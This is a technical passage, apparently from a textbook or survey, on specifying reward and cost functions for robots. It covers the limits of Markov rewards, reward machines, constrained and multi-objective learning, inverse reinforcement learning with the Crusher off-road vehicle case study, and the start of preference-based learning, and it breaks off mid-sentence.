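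*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks Markov rewards can express. It considers tasks stated as a set of acceptable controllers, a ranking of controllers or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each form includes tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

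The lane car has a similar problem if the road has two obstacles and the car returns to the lane centre between them. It may pass them on either side, but it should pass both on the same side so that other drivers can predict its path. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for passing the first obstacle on the left and on the right, and b_L and b_R the rewards at the second. The four possible drives earn:

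| Drive | Acceptable? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a_L + b_L |
| Right, right | Yes | a_R + b_R |
| Left, right | No | a_L + b_R |
| Right, left | No | a_R + b_L |

The rewards for the two acceptable drives add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable drives score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies b_L and b_R by the same factor.

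The engineer could avoid the problem by accepting only one controller, such as the one that always passes on the left. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward that works for any single controller whose action depends only on the current state. The robot gets +1 when it does what that controller would do and −1 otherwise. But an engineer who can write this reward already has the controller and doesn't need the optimiser to find it, so the existence of a reward is weak evidence that it is easy to obtain.

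Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also argue that making the right controller score highest isn't enough. In a complex task the optimiser will rarely find the best controller, so the score must correctly rank the imperfect ones it does find. They apply this standard to the case where a designer has several rewards and a rule for combining their average totals. They prove that one Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a linear weighting. Except in trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities (safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker), ranking by the worst total, and setting limits on the totals.

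Abel and colleagues also measured how often random tasks are inexpressible. Each task was a random set of acceptable controllers in a tiny environment, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable controllers became less alike. Random tasks don't resemble the ones people give robots, so this is not an estimate of how often engineers will have the problem.

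"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a finite, fully known environment and an explicit statement of the task, which an engineer seldom has for a real robot. The paper also shows that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reuse a reward.

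### Giving the reward a memory

The two-obstacle task becomes easy if the state includes one extra bit that records which side of the first obstacle the car passed on. The reward at the second obstacle can then be 1 if the sides match and 0 if they don't. Similarly, a car that keeps running totals of time and risk can be penalized at each step for any increase in the larger total. If the totals are 3 for time and 5 for risk, one more unit of time adds no penalty, while one more unit of risk adds a penalty of 1.

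A reward machine adds such memory systematically. It is a small program that switches between a few internal states when certain events happen, and the reward depends on both its state and the event. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to collect gold or platinum and take it to a market. The machine records which metal the agent has collected and, on arrival, gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. An agent that does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap gets nothing. Once the machine's state is part of the robot's state, the reward is Markov again and standard learning algorithms work. Ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers, so they can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper introduces a version that can.

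Engineers can also write the task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula for the lane car might require it to eventually reach the end of the road and never touch an obstacle. *RLAF* (2025) instead uses an automaton, much like a reward machine, to rank pairs of trajectory segments, and learns a reward from those rankings. This often worked better than reward machines or temporal-logic methods in gridworlds and continuous simulations.

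Each extra yes-or-no fact the robot has to remember can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. Somebody also has to build detectors for the events being remembered, which is the measurement problem again. A record of the past is less useful for requirements about what the robot *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't express these either.

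### When preferences fit on one scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. For the hypothesis to hold, these preferences must satisfy five conditions.

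| Condition | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | "I can't compare a late patient with a frightened cyclist" |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle | Swerve over wait, wait over creep, creep over swerve |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | A limit on average risk |
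| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | "No time saved is worth any chance of hitting a child" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first step multiplies the strength of all preferences about what follows by one factor, from 0 to 1 | "Pass the second obstacle on the same side as the first" |

The first four conditions are the classical ones of utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If they hold, a single scale can express the designer's preferences, because every history h has a utility u(h) and the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far, it can then be defined as the change in utility at that step.

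The fifth condition removes this need for a full memory. With t for a single step and h for whatever follows it, the utility has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is a Markov reward. The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step, so using one fixed discount is an additional assumption. The two-obstacle task violates the fifth condition because the first step reverses the preference about the second, and no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

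Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for this form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, in practice, a designer who writes down a reward gives up any goals that can't be compared or traded off against each other.

Continuity is the condition that people concerned with safety are most likely to reject, at least in words. But most people who say that no time saved is worth any chance of hitting a child still accept that chance when they drive to the shops. The break-even calculation for the collision penalty in the previous section assumes continuity, which seems reasonable for a car that is going to drive at all.

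A single scale can represent dislike of risk. Many people would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility equal to the square root of the total matches this preference, giving 2.24 for the certain option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. This utility breaks the fifth condition, because another unit is worth less when the total is already large. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express such a curved function of the return, but a reward that depends on the running total can.

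### One reward or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim instead that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Their best argument is that pursuing a goal in a complex world requires many abilities. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. As evidence they cite AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward based on whether it won or lost. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, but AlphaZero learned them together. Silver and colleagues add that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

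Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent systems have conflicting objectives, that weighted sums miss some of the possible trade-offs, and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They recommend giving the system a separate reward for each objective. A system that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and can report which trade-offs it made. Their most important argument for robotics is that even if a single reward might produce the right behaviour in theory, nobody may be able to design it. Describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help an engineer write a reward that makes a robot behave like a squirrel.

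Bowling and colleagues' theorem supports Silver's side on one point, which is that a designer with several objectives can still have a single scale. A taxi's designer may care about safety, punctuality and energy use, and one scale can cover all three if the preferences meet the theorem's conditions. A robot with several rewards also needs some rule for combining them, because it has to choose one action. But the theorem proves that the scale exists only for a designer whose preferences are already complete. Most engineers are still working out what they want, and for them Vamplew and colleagues' approach seems more useful, which is to keep the objectives separate, train several controllers and choose after seeing what each one does. AlphaZero is weak evidence against this approach, because the rules of Go supply the score.

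### When the people affected disagree

Everything so far assumes one designer with one set of preferences. Disagreement is a separate difficulty, because each person's preferences can fit on a scale even if the group has no agreed scale. For example, the lane car's passenger might give time a weight of 3 and risk a weight of 1, while a cyclist on the same road might do the reverse.

| Controller | Passenger's cost | Cyclist's cost | Sum |
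|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Wait | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Creep | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Creeping is both people's second choice, but it has the highest sum. The sum is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying all of the cyclist's costs by ten doesn't change the cyclist's preferences, but the sums become 310 for swerving, 130 for waiting and 264 for creeping, so waiting alone has the lowest sum.

Skalse and Abate compare their result on combined rewards to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the group as a whole have utilities of the kind described above, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and measuring preferences more accurately won't either, so somebody has to decide how much each person counts.

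In practice the engineer often decides by choosing the reward. Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't have this power when the decision matters. For a reservoir that supplies farms, generates electricity and can flood the houses on its shore, they think the choice belongs to someone like the government. They want engineers to show the decision makers a range of controllers and their consequences. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) suggests starting from a set that contains a best controller for every possible choice of weights. This works if everyone judges outcomes by a weighted sum. But for the lane car the set needs only swerving and waiting, so people looking for a compromise might never hear about creeping.

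### Limits in place of weights

Many requirements are easier to state as limits than as weights. A constrained problem has the form

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ gₘ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ 0 for m = 1, …, M

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and there are M constraint functions gₘ, each written so that a negative total means a violation. The usual way to solve this is to give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λₘ, which is never negative, and combine everything into

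L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σₘ λₘ E[Σ γᵗ gₘ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The optimiser adjusts the controller π to make L larger, while a second update adjusts the multipliers to make L smaller. The second update raises λₘ while the robot violates constraint m and lowers it when the robot satisfies the constraint with a margin. At any given moment L is an ordinary weighted sum with the multipliers as its weights, which the algorithm sets using the limits the engineer chose.

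Suppose the lane car should lose as little time as possible with a risk of at most 7. Creeping is the fastest of the three controllers that complies, so the limit selects a controller that no choice of weights could. But the multiplier method, which minimises time + λ(risk − 7), won't find it. When λ is below 1, swerving minimises this sum but breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, waiting minimises it and stays below the limit, so λ falls. The car ends up switching between the two. If it swerves on 70 drives in 100 and waits on the other 30, its average risk is exactly 7 and its average time lost is 3, which is better than creeping if the limit applies to the average. If the limit applies to every drive, the engineer has to write the constraint that way.

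A limit on average risk also can't come from preferences on a single scale. Creeping is better than swerving, because swerving breaks the limit. But if waiting replaces half the drives in both cases, the average (time, risk) becomes (8, 3) with creeping and (5, 5) with swerving. Both now comply and swerving is faster, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example. Some people will see this as a reason to distrust hard limits and others as a reason to distrust independence, but an engineer with a legal limit has to meet it either way.

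### A robot trained on constraints alone

Ishihara and colleagues took this approach to its extreme when they trained the six-legged robot Tachyon 3 to stand up. They set the reward r to zero, which left only the constraints. Besides the conditions on pose, falling, floor contact and hip speed described earlier, they required the body to be level at the end. They applied the pose condition only at the final time step, because they didn't care how the robot reached that pose.

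The multipliers changed as the robot learned. The multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The multiplier for keeping the body level increased until about midway through training, then decreased once the robot had mastered this, which gave the harder conditions more influence. An engineer tuning fixed weights would have had to find one compromise for all of training.

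In simulation, the team compared the method with five hand-designed rewards, all of which failed. They used only the pose and falling constraints for this comparison, so the method's advantage didn't come from extra terms. They then trained a controller with all five types of constraint and tested it on the real robot without further training. It stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, ten from the simulation and nine harder ones with extended legs. This is a good result, but it covers only one task on one robot, and they didn't test the hand-designed rewards on the hardware.

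The constraints still competed with each other. Adding the level-body condition reduced the final tilt from about 4 degrees to less than 0.1, but made the robot's final pose slightly less accurate. The body touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time with all five types of constraint and 0.5 per cent with only the pose and falling constraints, so banning floor contact had no clear benefit in the full version. A trained controller may satisfy even a "hard" constraint only approximately.

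A usable statement of the task was not enough to produce a controller, because the choice of learning algorithm also mattered. Two of the three existing algorithms tested with constraints failed to learn the task, and the third learned it more slowly than the paper's own algorithm.

The designer still had to choose which conditions to include, when each one applies and what its threshold is. The designer also had to define a fall, which here means that more than five wheels are higher than the hip joints. The team started training from nearly upright poses, gradually moved to harder ones, and ended a run whenever a hip moved too fast. Ishihara and colleagues say that constraints alone may not suit a task such as walking as fast as possible, where the designer has no particular threshold in mind, and suggest combining them with a reward in such cases.

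## Inferring the cost function from demonstrations

An engineer who can't settle on the weights or limits in a cost function may still know someone who drives well. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of that person's driving to search for a reward or cost function under which the driving would be optimal. An optimiser can then use that function on roads where the person has never driven. The engineer usually still chooses the features, so the algorithm learns only their weights from the recordings.

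### Kalman's question

Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control, and they were working on it in the 1960s. They often picked a quadratic cost, as they still do, by adjusting it until the controller looked good. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, quotes two engineers who admitted this: "The real criterion of performance is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure."

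Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given controller is optimal. The simplified car from the LQR calculation is the easiest case. Weights of Q = 4 on its offset and R = 25 on its steering produced a controller that steers back by 0.4 radians for every metre of offset. For this car the gain is K = √(Q/R), so an observer who measures 0.4 can conclude only that Q/R is 0.16. The pairs (4, 25) and (16, 100) fit equally well, but this ambiguity does no harm here.

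Some controllers are not optimal for any such cost. Suppose, more realistically, that steering turns the car and its heading then carries it sideways. The offset changes at 10 times the heading angle, and the command u sets how fast the heading changes. The controller is u = −k₁ × offset − k₂ × heading. With a weight of 1 on u², working the Riccati equation backwards gives

weight on offset² = k₁²

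weight on heading² = k₂² − 20k₁

With k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 4, the weights are 0.16 and 8, and the car returns smoothly to the lane centre. With k₂ = 1, the car settles only after weaving across the centre several times, and the weight on heading is −7. A negative weight rewards pointing away from the direction of the road, so weaving would be optimal only for someone who wanted that.

Kalman's main theorem is that, for a linear system with one command, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) later showed that every controller that responds linearly to the current state is optimal for some cost if the cost may also contain products of states and commands. The weaving car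 then has a cost function too, so calling a controller optimal means little unless we restrict the allowed cost functions.

Obermayer and Muckler applied the calculation to people, using published equations for how human operators correct a tracking error to compute the weights that would make each operator optimal. There were too few equations to determine every weight, so they set the weight on the command to 1 and left out products of different states. Many of the remaining weights were negative. In one data set, all eight operator models had at least one negative weight, which taken literally means that the operator wanted more of some error. Obermayer and Muckler suspected that their assumptions were wrong instead. People may minimise something other than squared errors, or the published equations may have left out a signal that the operators were responding to. When they added a moderate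 response to one such signal, the negative weight in that model disappeared.

### What one swerve reveals

The lane car's cost function is w_d × deviation + w_c × collision − w_p × progress. Suppose an operator demonstrates the swerve, and fix w_p at 1 so that the other weights are in metres of progress. If the swerve is the best of the three drives compared earlier, it must cost less than staying parked and less than the crash:

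6w_d − 100 < 0, so w_d < 16.7

6w_d − 100 < w_c − 60, so w_c > 6w_d − 40

Weights of 1 on progress, 5 on deviation and 0 on collision satisfy both conditions. The swerve has a cost of −70, the crash −60 and parking 0. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that collisions are bad. When a crash ends the run, the car loses 40 metres of progress, which is enough to explain why the operator went round. Even a collision weight of −9, a small bonus for crashing, would fit the demonstration.

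Comparing the swerve with more drives helps a little. The operator could also have stopped at 50 metres, and the decision to carry on implies that w_d is below 8.3, the limit worked out earlier. This comparison adds no information about w_c, because neither drive includes a collision.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the question from Kalman's linear systems to any task with a finite number of states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal controller. Written out in full, it is

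(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R lists the reward in each state. P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the robot takes the demonstrator's action, and Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities for action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the robot follows the demonstrator from there on. In every state, the demonstrated action must therefore lead, on average, to states with at least as high a return as any other action would.

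A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition because it makes every controller optimal. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the demonstrated controller scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. For the lane car, widening the margin between the swerve and the crash means raising the collision weight w_c as far as the engineer allows. The resulting weight would be large, but its size would come from the engineer's limit rather than from the operator.

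### Matching the totals instead of the weights

Abbeel and Ng found a way to avoid identifying the weights at all. If the true cost is a weighted sum of known features, two controllers with the same average feature totals have the same average cost, whatever the weights are. The learner therefore only has to satisfy

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

where ζ is a trajectory, P(ζ) is the probability that the learner produces it, f(ζ) is its list of feature totals, and f̃ is the average list in the demonstrations. For the swerve, f̃ is 100 metres of progress, 6 of deviation and 0 collisions. A controller that matches these three numbers does as well as the operator even if nobody ever finds out what a collision should cost.

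The algorithm builds a collection of controllers. At each step, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every controller in the collection by as much as possible, trains a new controller for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator much of an advantage. The result is a random mixture, which picks one of the controllers at the start of each run.

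Controllers that match the demonstrated totals can still behave differently. Suppose the operator stays out one step longer than necessary, for a deviation of 8. A controller could match that by doing the same on every drive, or by making the tight swerve on half its drives and staying on the wrong side for two extra steps on the other half, since 6 and 10 average 8. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, object that matching controllers "can differ wildly". They add that on real problems almost no optimal controller has exactly the demonstrated totals, because the people giving demonstrations are rarely optimal.

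### Requiring a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a single cost function that an ordinary path planner could use. With costs in place of their rewards, the method looks for the smallest weights w such that, for every alternative path y,

cost of demonstration ≤ cost of y − L(y) + slack

The loss L(y) measures how far y strays from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states it visits that the demonstrator did not. The more a path differs from the demonstration, the more its cost must exceed the demonstration's, which rules out the all-zero solution. The slack lets the method violate this condition, for a penalty, when the demonstrator was not quite optimal.

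There may be too many alternative paths for a computer to list, but the condition holds for all of them if it holds for the path where it is hardest to satisfy. A planner can find that path by minimising cost minus loss. If the path contains more of some feature, such as steep ground, than the demonstration does, the method raises the weight on that feature, and if it contains less, the method lowers the weight. The planner then runs again with the new weights.

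The method chooses the smallest weights that satisfy its constraints. For the lane car, suppose that the crash and the parked drive must each cost at least 10 more than the swerve, and that no weight may be negative. If progress is measured in metres, the smallest weights give lane-keeping no value and make a collision as bad as losing 2.5 centimetres of progress. If progress is measured in hundreds of metres, the same demonstration makes a collision as bad as losing 60 metres. Penalising large weights favours features with large numerical values, so the engineer's choice of units determines trade-offs that the operator's demonstration left unspecified.

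### Allowing for a noisy driver

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to matching feature totals, but added a rule for choosing among the many mixtures that match. They take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the totals permit and so adds no preferences of its own. When the outcomes of actions are certain, this gives each trajectory the probability

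P(ζ) = exp(−cost(ζ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal costs are equally likely, and every extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. At the best fit, the learner's average totals equal the demonstrator's. An occasional bad drive no longer contradicts the model, because the model expects some.

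"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for assuming that drivers take the fastest route. The gains are modest, and the test doesn't measure how well a robot would drive using the inferred cost function.

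The overall size of the weights also affects the formula's predictions. With weights of 1, 5 and 0, the lane car's operator is predicted to crash about once for every 22,000 swerves. Dividing all three weights by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the predicted crash rate to 27 per cent of drives. If such an erratic operator drives 100 times without hitting anything, that is good evidence that collisions matter. With the other two weights kept at their reduced values, the collision weight must equal about 36 metres of progress to bring the predicted crash rate down to 1 per cent. A clean record from the more consistent operator would be very little evidence, because the formula predicts almost no crashes for that operator anyway.

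Even this evidence raises the inferred collision weight slowly, by only 23 metres of progress for each tenfold drop in the crash rate. At one crash in 5 million drives, the weight is about 144 metres, whereas the earlier risk calculation put it at about 200 million metres for the same rate. The figures differ because the maximum entropy formula treats a crash as a path the driver occasionally chooses, but most real crashes are accidents, which can happen even to a driver who cares enormously about avoiding them.

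### When the ambiguity does harm

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect data would not. One reason is that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward never changes which controller is best, so recordings of the best controller can't reveal whether the reward included such a term.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that the ambiguity is a problem only if it affects what the engineer wants to do with the reward. For the lane car, collision weights of 0 and 50 lead to the same swerve, so either works on this road. But if a barrier at 60 metres blocked the whole road, a deviation weight of 5 and a collision weight of 0 would give a cost of −50 for stopping at 50 metres and −60 for driving into the barrier. The car would drive into the barrier, even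 though its cost function explains the operator's recorded drive perfectly. Ng and Russell valued reward functions because they transfer to new situations, but an inferred one transfers safely only to the extent that the demonstrations determine it.

The natural remedy is to record the operator in a different environment. If the operator stops in front of the barrier, w_c must be above 10. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for demonstrators who choose somewhat at random, much as in Ziebart and colleagues' model. They show that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. An engineer can seldom change how an operator discounts the future, but can choose varied roads. Recordings on varied roads still can't identify a collision weight anywhere near 200 million.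 Asking the operator to compare drives, including ones nobody should ever perform, is a more direct way to estimate it.

### Drivers who make mistakes

Each of these methods assumes that people act on their preferences optimally, nearly optimally, or with a particular kind of random error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a difficulty separate from ambiguity, because the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex to model exactly.

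Under the strictest assumption, a small error in a demonstration can badly distort the inferred cost. The operator who stays out one step too long has a deviation of 8, compared with 6 for the tight swerve, and makes the same progress. That drive can be optimal only if 8w_d ≤ 6w_d, so w_d must be zero or negative, and the inferred cost no longer penalizes leaving the lane.

The Crusher team met this problem on real terrain. Crusher was an off-road vehicle built to cross steep slopes, ditches, boulders and dense vegetation, and its cost function is the one whose engineering effort Bagnell recalled. The full account is by Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*. (This David Silver is not the co-author of *Reward is enough*.)

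### Learning what Crusher's terrain should cost

Crusher's perception system divided the ground into cells and described each one with a list of features, such as the height of objects and the density of vegetation. Systems of this kind often use dozens of features per cell. A cost function turned each cell's features into one number, and a planner looked for the path with the lowest total. These numbers determined, for example, how far the robot would push through dense bushes to avoid a small ditch. Engineers usually tune such functions by hand, which Silver and colleagues call one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics. Crusher's engineers had to retune the function whenever the perception system changed, and after a bad drive they often could not tell whether the fault lay in perception, the planner or the cost function.

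Their replacement, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), builds on maximum margin planning and leaves the planner alone. It begins with the same cost everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. For each path that an expert drew or drove, the planner finds the cheapest route between the same two points. During training, cells away from the expert's path get a discount, so that the expert's path has to win by a margin.
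2. The program marks the cells on the planner's route as too cheap and those on the expert's path as too expensive. Cells on both routes cancel out.
3. A standard regression method finds a function R of the features that is positive for the first group and negative for the second. Because R depends on features and not on location, the correction carries over to similar ground elsewhere.
4. The program multiplies the old cost by exp(ηR), where η sets the size of the step. This keeps every cost positive, as many planners require.

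Unlike the weighted sums used so far, the resulting cost can depend on the features in nonlinear ways. For example, a steep slope might raise the cost much more if it is also covered in loose rock.

The team changed the algorithm to handle imperfect demonstrations. If the expert took a needlessly long way across uniform grass, no positive cost for grass can explain the path, and the basic algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass. Giving the "too cheap" and "too expensive" groups equal total influence stops this. To handle small wobbles, the program treats the expert's path as the middle of a narrow corridor and learns from the lowest-cost route inside it. In one illustration, two of the drawn paths ran slightly too close to some trees, and this correction tripled the trees' learned cost. However, a corridor that is too wide removes details the expert meant to show.

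The third defence deals with drives recorded on the vehicle. When an expert heads into a dead end and turns back, the recording looks as if the expert had planned the detour from the start. The program discards such moments if they fit much worse than the rest of the drive. Dropping about a tenth of one recording improved the fit to the rest of it and, slightly, to other drives.

### Crusher's field runs and the designers' hours

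The first application was to maps made from satellite and aerial data, which Crusher used to plan routes before its own sensors could see the ground. On a site of about 60 square kilometres, the team compared a learned map with one that engineers had made by sorting the terrain into classes and assigning each a cost. A colleague who had not worked on these costs drew test paths. The planner followed the test paths more closely with the learned map, which had a validation loss 23 per cent lower than the engineered one.

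Crusher then drove two courses at different sites, once with each map.

| Course and map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost incurred | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
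| Second, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, the vehicle drove slightly farther but incurred 23 per cent less cost on the first course and 15 per cent less on the second. Crusher's onboard perception system measured this cost by rating the ground the vehicle drove over with a separate, hand-engineered cost function. That function had not learned from the same paths as the map, so the map was not judged by its own costs. But hand-engineering was the practice the team wanted to replace, and the function is only a proxy for safety. When each stretch between waypoints was treated as a separate trial, the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the improvement in speed only at the 10 per cent level.

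Preparing an engineered map for a field test took one to two days, while drawing example paths for a learned map took one to two hours. In a timed comparison on 2 square kilometres, an expert spent 40 minutes on the terrain classes and 20 minutes tuning their costs for the engineered map, but 12 minutes drawing paths for the learned one. The learned map also had a lower validation loss, 0.43 compared with 0.56.

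Over more than three years, the engineers had recorded 145 changes to the structure of the onboard cost function and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimated that this work had easily taken hundreds of hours. The demonstrations that replaced it took a few hours, during which safety operators drove the vehicle by remote control for about 3 kilometres in total. The team compared the old function with three learned ones over more than 150 kilometres.

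The first learned function was trained with a planner that ignored how sharply Crusher could turn. It made the vehicle too aggressive, and safety stops doubled, from about 8 to 16 in 295 stretches. When the team trained with the planner that steered the vehicle, the rate was close to the old one. The best version also adjusted each demonstration to manoeuvres this planner could carry out. It drove a little faster than the engineered function, with about 9 safety stops. The right costs depended partly on the program that would use them, as with the walking robots whose reward weights suited only one learning algorithm.

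This is some of the clearest evidence, in terms of labour, that specifying the cost function is the bottleneck. With the planner fixed, specifying it by hand took hundreds of expert hours, and demonstrations cut that to a few. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because it leaves out the time spent inventing LEARCH and building the features that the learned function reused. The perception system was also still changing, which probably accounts for some of the 145 structural changes. Still, the gap is very large, and demonstrations recorded as raw sensor data can be reprocessed after the next change to perception without anyone driving again.

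### Cars in car parks

Drivers have preferences about more than terrain. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to a robotic car in a car park. The car's planner used one set of costs for the overall route and another for smoothing the path. Engineers would normally balance these terms by hand, but the algorithm inferred the balance from a few demonstrated trajectories. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) later showed how to learn preferences about manoeuvres too. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the learned settings produced better driving than hand-tuned ones and took less of the expert's time.

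### When a feature is missing

No choice of weights can express a preference about something the cost function doesn't measure. Suppose the obstacle in the lane is sometimes a box and sometimes a child. The operator passes the box with half a metre to spare, for the usual deviation of 6, but gives the child an extra metre. The wider swerve starts earlier and ends later, with offsets of 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 metres, for a deviation of 12. If the only features are progress, deviation and collision, the wide swerve differs from the narrow one only in its larger deviation, so it can be optimal only if w_d is zero or less. The effect on the weights would be the same if the operator had swerved that widely through carelessness.

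Adding one more feature fixes this. The feature counts the steps on which the car passes within a metre of a child, which is 2 for the tight swerve and 0 for the wide one. If its weight is w_k, the wide swerve is at least as good as the tight one when 12w_d ≤ 6w_d + 2w_k, or w_k ≥ 3w_d. The lane penalty w_d can now be positive, and the demonstration implies that passing close to a child for one step is at least as bad as being 3 metres off centre.

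Crusher's timed test gives an idea of how much features matter in practice. The team ran LEARCH on the full set of features and again on only the engineers' five terrain classes. With the five classes, the validation loss was 0.52, which was 0.04 lower than the engineered map's because the weights were better. The richer description of the ground lowered the loss by another 0.09. The five classes left out distinctions that mattered to the expert, such as differences within a class, and more demonstrations could not recover them.

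A program can build some missing features itself. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) extended maximum margin planning to add new features, each found by a simple classifier or regression. On Crusher, a few such features improved the onboard cost function, but too many made it overfit the training drives. These features all combine existing measurements, so if the sensors can't distinguish a child from a box, someone has to build a detector before any method can learn to treat them differently.

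The demonstrations can at least help show where a detector is needed. Silver and colleagues suggest that an engineer review the moments the consistency filter discards. Some will be the expert's mistakes, but in others the expert may have reacted to something Crusher's perception system could not represent.

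## Inferring the score from comparisons, corrections and the engineer's own draft

The operator's swerve left the collision weight almost undetermined, partly because nobody demonstrates a crash. But most people can watch two simulated drives, one of which ends in a crash, and pick the better one. To score drives from 1 to 10, they would have to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently to hundreds of drives. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people compared clips of simulated robots much more consistently than they scored them. People can also compare runs they could never demonstrate, such as those of a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own.

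A choice between two runs carries at most one bit of information and does not show how much better the chosen run is.

### From choices to weights

In the lane car example with w_p fixed at 1, parking has a cost of 0 and crashing has a cost of w_c − 60. If the operator says that parking is better, w_c must be above 60. The demonstrated swerve could not establish this bound.

People sometimes answer carelessly or contradict each other, so most methods treat an answer as evidence rather than as a strict condition. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If runs A and B have returns R_A and R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

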